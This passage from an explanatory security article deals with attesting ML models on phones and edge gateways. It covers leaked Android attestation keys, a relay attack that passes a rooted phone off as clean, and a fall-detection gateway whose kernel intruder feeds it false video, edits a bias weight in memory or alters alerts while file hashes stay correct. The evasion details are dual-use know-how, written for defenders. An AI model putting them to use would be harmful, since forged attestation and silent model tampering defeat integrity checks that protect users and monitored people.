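The attacks affect the shop gateway indirectly. Its vendor might accept a PAL\*M record from a server as evidence that somebody quantized the model correctly, or release the model's key through a service like OPAQUE's. An attacker with a stolen server key could forge that record or obtain the model's key. Help Net Security reports that OPAQUE refers its users to the research on physical attacks and doesn't claim to have solved the problem.

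### Leaked attestation keys on phones

An attacker with a leaked attestation key can write and sign a certificate that describes a locked phone with an intact boot chain, without having to break the security of the phone they are using. Le Guevel mentions TrickyStore, a tool that inserts such a key into Android's key storage on a phone the user controls, and notes that people can buy leaked sets of keys.

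Older phones share factory-installed keys in large batches, so an attacker with one leaked key can impersonate any phone in the batch. In response, Google publishes a revocation list. Each entry marks a key as revoked or temporarily suspended and can give a reason, such as a compromised key or a software flaw. Good keys don't appear on the list, so a server has to look up every certificate in the chain and accept those that aren't listed.

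Unlike most of the repairs above, a revocation doesn't have to reach the phone. It takes effect when an app's server checks the revocation list, so a leaked key keeps working with any server that never checks. Checking the list may also cause every honest owner in the batch to fail attestation along with the attacker.

Newer phones get their short-lived certificates through remote key provisioning, after proving to Google's servers that their key generation is sound. Google can then cut off a single phone, and an attacker who steals a key has less time to use it. The change has been slow:

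| Android version | Change |
|---|---|
| 12 | Google adds remote provisioning to Android's source code |
| 14 | Google can update the provisioning software separately from the system |
| 16 | Phones that launch with this version support only remote provisioning |

Phones that launched with earlier versions may still have factory keys, so servers will have to support both kinds of key for years. Short-lived certificates also don't stop an attacker who controls a phone's TEE, since the phone can keep requesting new ones until Google notices.

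### A clean phone's report for a rooted phone

Le Guevel's own demonstration, published by the security company Quarkslab on 11 August 2026, did not need a stolen key. It was a relay attack of the kind Parno analysed for TPMs, and it used two ordinary Android phones, one rooted with an unlocked bootloader and the other locked and unmodified.

Le Guevel first ran a test app on the rooted phone. The phone's hardware correctly reported the unlocked bootloader, and the test server rejected the phone. Le Guevel then changed the app in memory so that it sent the server's challenge to a second app on the clean phone. The second app got a report from that phone's hardware and sent it back to the first app, which passed it to the server. The report met all the server's requirements because it had a genuine certificate chain, contained the right challenge and showed a locked bootloader.

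Both apps and the server were Le Guevel's own, so the demonstration doesn't show how many real services would accept such a report. Le Guevel recommends a six-step server procedure, from verifying the signatures to consulting the revocation list. No step checks the name and signing certificate of the app that requested the report. Android includes both in the report, and in this case they would have shown that the request came from the second app.

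Le Guevel advises servers to rely only on the fields that the secure hardware enforces, which don't include the app's identity. But checking the app's identity should still have exposed this relay, because nobody had tampered with Android on the clean phone. The Birmingham team's formal models suggest the same.

Every Android attestation certificate has serial number 1 and the same subject name, so a server can't use these fields to tell phones apart.

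Le Guevel describes the relay as suited to a one-time check by an app. The report's private key stays in the clean phone. If the server required the app to sign every later request with that key, the attack would be harder but still possible, because the attacker would have to keep the clean phone connected and send it each request to sign.

The relay does not depend on any fault in the clean phone's software or hardware. In a model check, it lets an app on the rooted phone run an altered model and send the approved model's digest with a report from the clean phone, which has never loaded either model.

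### A correct hash on a compromised gateway

Suppose an intruder who wants the shop gateway to miss falls takes over its kernel through a flaw in its network code. The intruder does not change the model package, so all four files still match the manifest. Secure boot passed at the last start, and the TPM reports the approved kernel and weights. The intruder can interfere in three places.

The first is the input video, which reaches the model through the kernel's camera driver. The intruder records a minute of an empty aisle and supplies the recording instead of the live picture. The model processes the recording correctly and so reports an empty aisle.

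The second is the copy of the weights in memory. The last layer of an image classifier usually adds a constant, called a bias, to the score for each label. To keep the numbers small, assume that the gateway has only two labels, "person on floor" with score a and "empty aisle" with score b. It turns the scores into a probability of a fall:

p = e^a / (e^a + e^b)

For a frame that shows a fall, let a = 4.1 and b = 1.3. Then p is about 94%, and the gateway raises an alert. If the intruder lowers the bias for "person on floor" by 5, the same frame gives a = −0.9, p falls to about 10%, and the gateway raises no alert. If the 4 GiB file stores its weights as four-byte numbers, the intruder has changed one number out of about 1.07 billion, and only in memory. The file is unchanged, so hashing it again would give the approved digest.

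The third is the output. After the model detects a fall, the intruder changes the label or discards the message before the gateway encrypts it. Signing each alert wouldn't prevent this, because the software that requests the signature runs under the intruder's kernel.

The monitoring service could look for the effects instead:

| What the intruder alters | File hash | TPM report | Saved frames, run again on a clean computer | Unannounced staged fall |
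|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video before it reaches the model | Correct | Passes | Same result, if the gateway saved the false frames | No alert |
| Weights in memory | Correct | Passes | Different result | No alert |
| Alert after the model | Correct | Passes | Different result | No alert |

Running saved frames again takes little effort, but it can miss tampering because the intruder also controls what the gateway saves. A camera that signed and numbered its own frames would solve this problem. The staged fall tests everything from lens to alert, but it would miss a change that affects only one person, such as a particular thief, unless that person took part.

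Restarting the gateway removes the intruder, but they can return through the same network flaw, perhaps within minutes. If they have also used a boot flaw like the one on the Jetson boards, the restart may not remove them.

Phone owners have the same three options and sometimes a stronger motive. For example, an app might estimate a person's age from a selfie on the phone, so that the picture never leaves it, and tell a website only whether the person is over 18. A teenager with a rooted phone could supply someone else's picture, change the model in memory or edit the answer. Attestation should reveal the unlocked bootloader, unless the teenager also has a leaked key or a friend's clean phone. Holding a photograph of an adult in front of the camera might also work, and integrity checks would not detect it.

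People have used flaws of this kind outside laboratories. Criminals sold BlackLotus, and Temkin disclosed the Tegra flaw partly because another group was already advertising an equivalent exploit for the Nintendo Switch. In these cases, attackers and owners reached the layers from which they could alter a model, but the cases aren't evidence that any of them did.
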